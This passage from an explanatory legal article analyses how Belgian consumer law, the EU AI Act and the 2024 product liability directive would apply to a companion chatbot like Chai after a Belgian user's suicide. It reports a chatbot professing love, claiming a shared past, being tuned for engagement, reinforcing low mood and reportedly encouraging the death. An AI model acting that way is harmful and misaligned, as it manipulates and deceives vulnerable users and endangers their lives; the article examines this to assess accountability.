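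The complainants based their main argument on the safety rules in Belgium's Code of Economic Law, which require companies to make sure that their products and services are reasonably safe in normal or foreseeable use. No safety standard for AI chatbots existed, so the complainants relied on European guidelines from 2004 on dangerous consumer products and from 2019 on trustworthy AI. Under the 2004 guidelines, manufacturers should assess a product's risks before selling it, and the complainants strongly doubted that Chai had done so. They also pointed out that Chai was supposedly available only from the age of 17, yet children of any age could use it.

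Second, the complainants argued that Chai advertised its chatbots as friends without adequately warning of false, sexual or violent messages on its website, in its terms or on its app store pages. They considered this a misleading trade practice and a failure to inform consumers about the product's main characteristics.

This second argument seems stronger, because the ministry could have tested it by reading the app store page, without deciding anything about Pierre's death. The safety argument relied largely on press reports and assumed that the chatbot had contributed to the suicide by encouraging it. The 2019 guidelines were also voluntary. It is not clear whether the ministry opened an investigation.

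Mindy Nunez Duffourc, who teaches private law at Maastricht University, said in a statement from TU Dresden (2025) that the law often does not classify AI characters as products, so they escape safety checks. Where new rules do treat them as products, she added, clear standards and effective oversight are still missing. She and her co-authors F. Gerrik Verhees and Stephen Gilbert want chatbots to meet set safety criteria. Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* describes how simple, openly available tools could test the chatbots continuously. Testing only once before launch would miss a lot, since companies keep changing their models and users keep adding characters.

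### An app like Chai under the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. To see what it changed, suppose a company launches an app in Belgium in December 2026 that works as Chai did in early 2023. Its characters are affectionate, its scoring model favours replies likely to keep people writing, and it does not refer users to a helpline. The Act would apply even if the company were American, because it covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market.

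The bans in Article 5 carry the heaviest penalties. They have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Dutch data protection authority's call for input on how to interpret them, *Manipulatieve, misleidende en uitbuitende AI-systemen* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). The final wording is broader than the draft that the Belgian academics wanted to strengthen. Besides subliminal techniques, it covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It protects individuals as well as groups from the exploitation of their vulnerabilities, and adds social or economic situation to age and disability as sources of vulnerability. A company can also break the rule by distorting people's behaviour unintentionally.

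The conditions are still demanding. To apply the ban on manipulation, a regulator would have to show that the app used such a technique, that this appreciably impaired users' ability to make an informed decision, that it led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A character that professes love and claims to remember a shared past might count as a deceptive technique. Whether the company used it "purposefully" is harder to say when a language model writes the lines. A remark like Thomas Rialan's to Vice about making Chai's model more emotional would help a regulator show that it did.

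Under the "reasonably likely" wording, a regulator would not have to prove that the app caused a particular death. It could test the app systematically with messages from simulated users in distress, much as De Standaard did on a small scale, and argue from the results that serious harm was likely. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and the lower of the two applies to small companies.

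The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would be harder to use. Severe depression may amount to a disability, but loneliness and fear about the climate are not among the vulnerabilities the ban lists. *Cognitive freedom and legal accountability*, an article from Tilburg University, criticises the Act's approach to manipulative AI more generally. According to its abstract, imprecise definitions and regulatory gaps weaken that approach.

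In *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp doubts that the Act will prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots at all. He accepts that it covers significant harm that builds up over time, but worries that a chatbot can reinforce someone's low mood over weeks or months through conversations that each seem insignificant. He cites the Belgian death as an example, using the stronger version of the story, in which the chatbot encouraged the man. The case also shows how hard such harm is to police, because a regulator looking at any one evening of Pierre's chats about overpopulation would probably have found nothing to object to.

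Article 50 would also require the company to tell users that they are talking to an AI system, a duty that has applied since August 2026. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction, but the company can leave it out if the fact is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. One line on the opening screen could be enough, even for someone who then uses the app every day for six weeks.

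The duty to disclose that a chatbot is not human is a sensible protection against deception, but it does very little about attachment. It would not have helped Pierre, who knew that Eliza was a chatbot. Krook considers such notices insufficient because people can form a close bond with a program while knowing what it is. He also cites an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which some users still believed a chatbot was human after it had been identified as a chatbot, and he points to growing evidence that labels can deepen users' trust.

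Michel's call for a higher risk classification was the demand most closely related to the case, but it failed for companion chatbots. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing, or if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, as some medical devices do. Companionship is not a listed purpose. The app would not normally be a medical device either, because that depends on the purpose its maker gives it, and Chai did not present its app as a mental health service.

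Oddly, this means a company that offers a chatbot to treat depression may have to meet strict requirements, while one that offers the same model to the same depressed person as a friend mostly has to display a notice. Krook focuses on therapeutic chatbots, but his worry that the user wants support while the company wants profit applies at least as much to chatbots offered as friends.

High-risk status would have required the company to assess and reduce foreseeable risks before launch, which is close to what Mieke De Ketelaere asked for when she compared chatbots with medicines. The company would also have had to build in record-keeping. But even if the EU had put companion apps on the high-risk list, the company in this example would not have to comply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed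 the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Liability for harm

A regulator can fine a company, but a bereaved family may also want compensation, which is closer to what Michel meant by responsibility. People in the EU have been able to claim for damage caused by defective products since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The EU updated these rules in a 2024 directive, which Belgium and the other member states have until 9 December 2026 to write into national law.

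Under the old rules, lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive settles this by including software. It also covers medically recognised damage to mental health, so a user who survived a crisis could claim, not only the family of one who died.

Michel's question about who is responsible has a fairly clear answer under the directive. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which would probably protect a group like EleutherAI. A company that builds such a model into a commercial app is liable for the result. The company would probably also be liable for characters its users write, since those characters run on its model and inside its app.

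The family would have to prove that the app was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The missing referral to a helpline and a model that goes along with a user's plan to die would be obvious defects to allege. Because the company knows its product better than the family does, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, such as its test results or how it scores replies. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, and the family has shown that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

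It is unclear how much disclosure would help in a case like Pierre's. It could show whether Chai's scoring model had chosen the replies he received, but not what state he was in before he first wrote to Eliza. Courts and coroners still reach findings on such questions. Krook mentions a British coroner who found that recommendation algorithms had contributed to a teenager's death by showing them large amounts of material about self-harm. A coroner does not award damages, but a court hearing a family's claim would face a similar question.

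The Commission had also proposed a directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm caused by fault in developing or using AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so such claims still depend on national law. The new product liability rules cannot help Pierre's family either, because they apply only to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.
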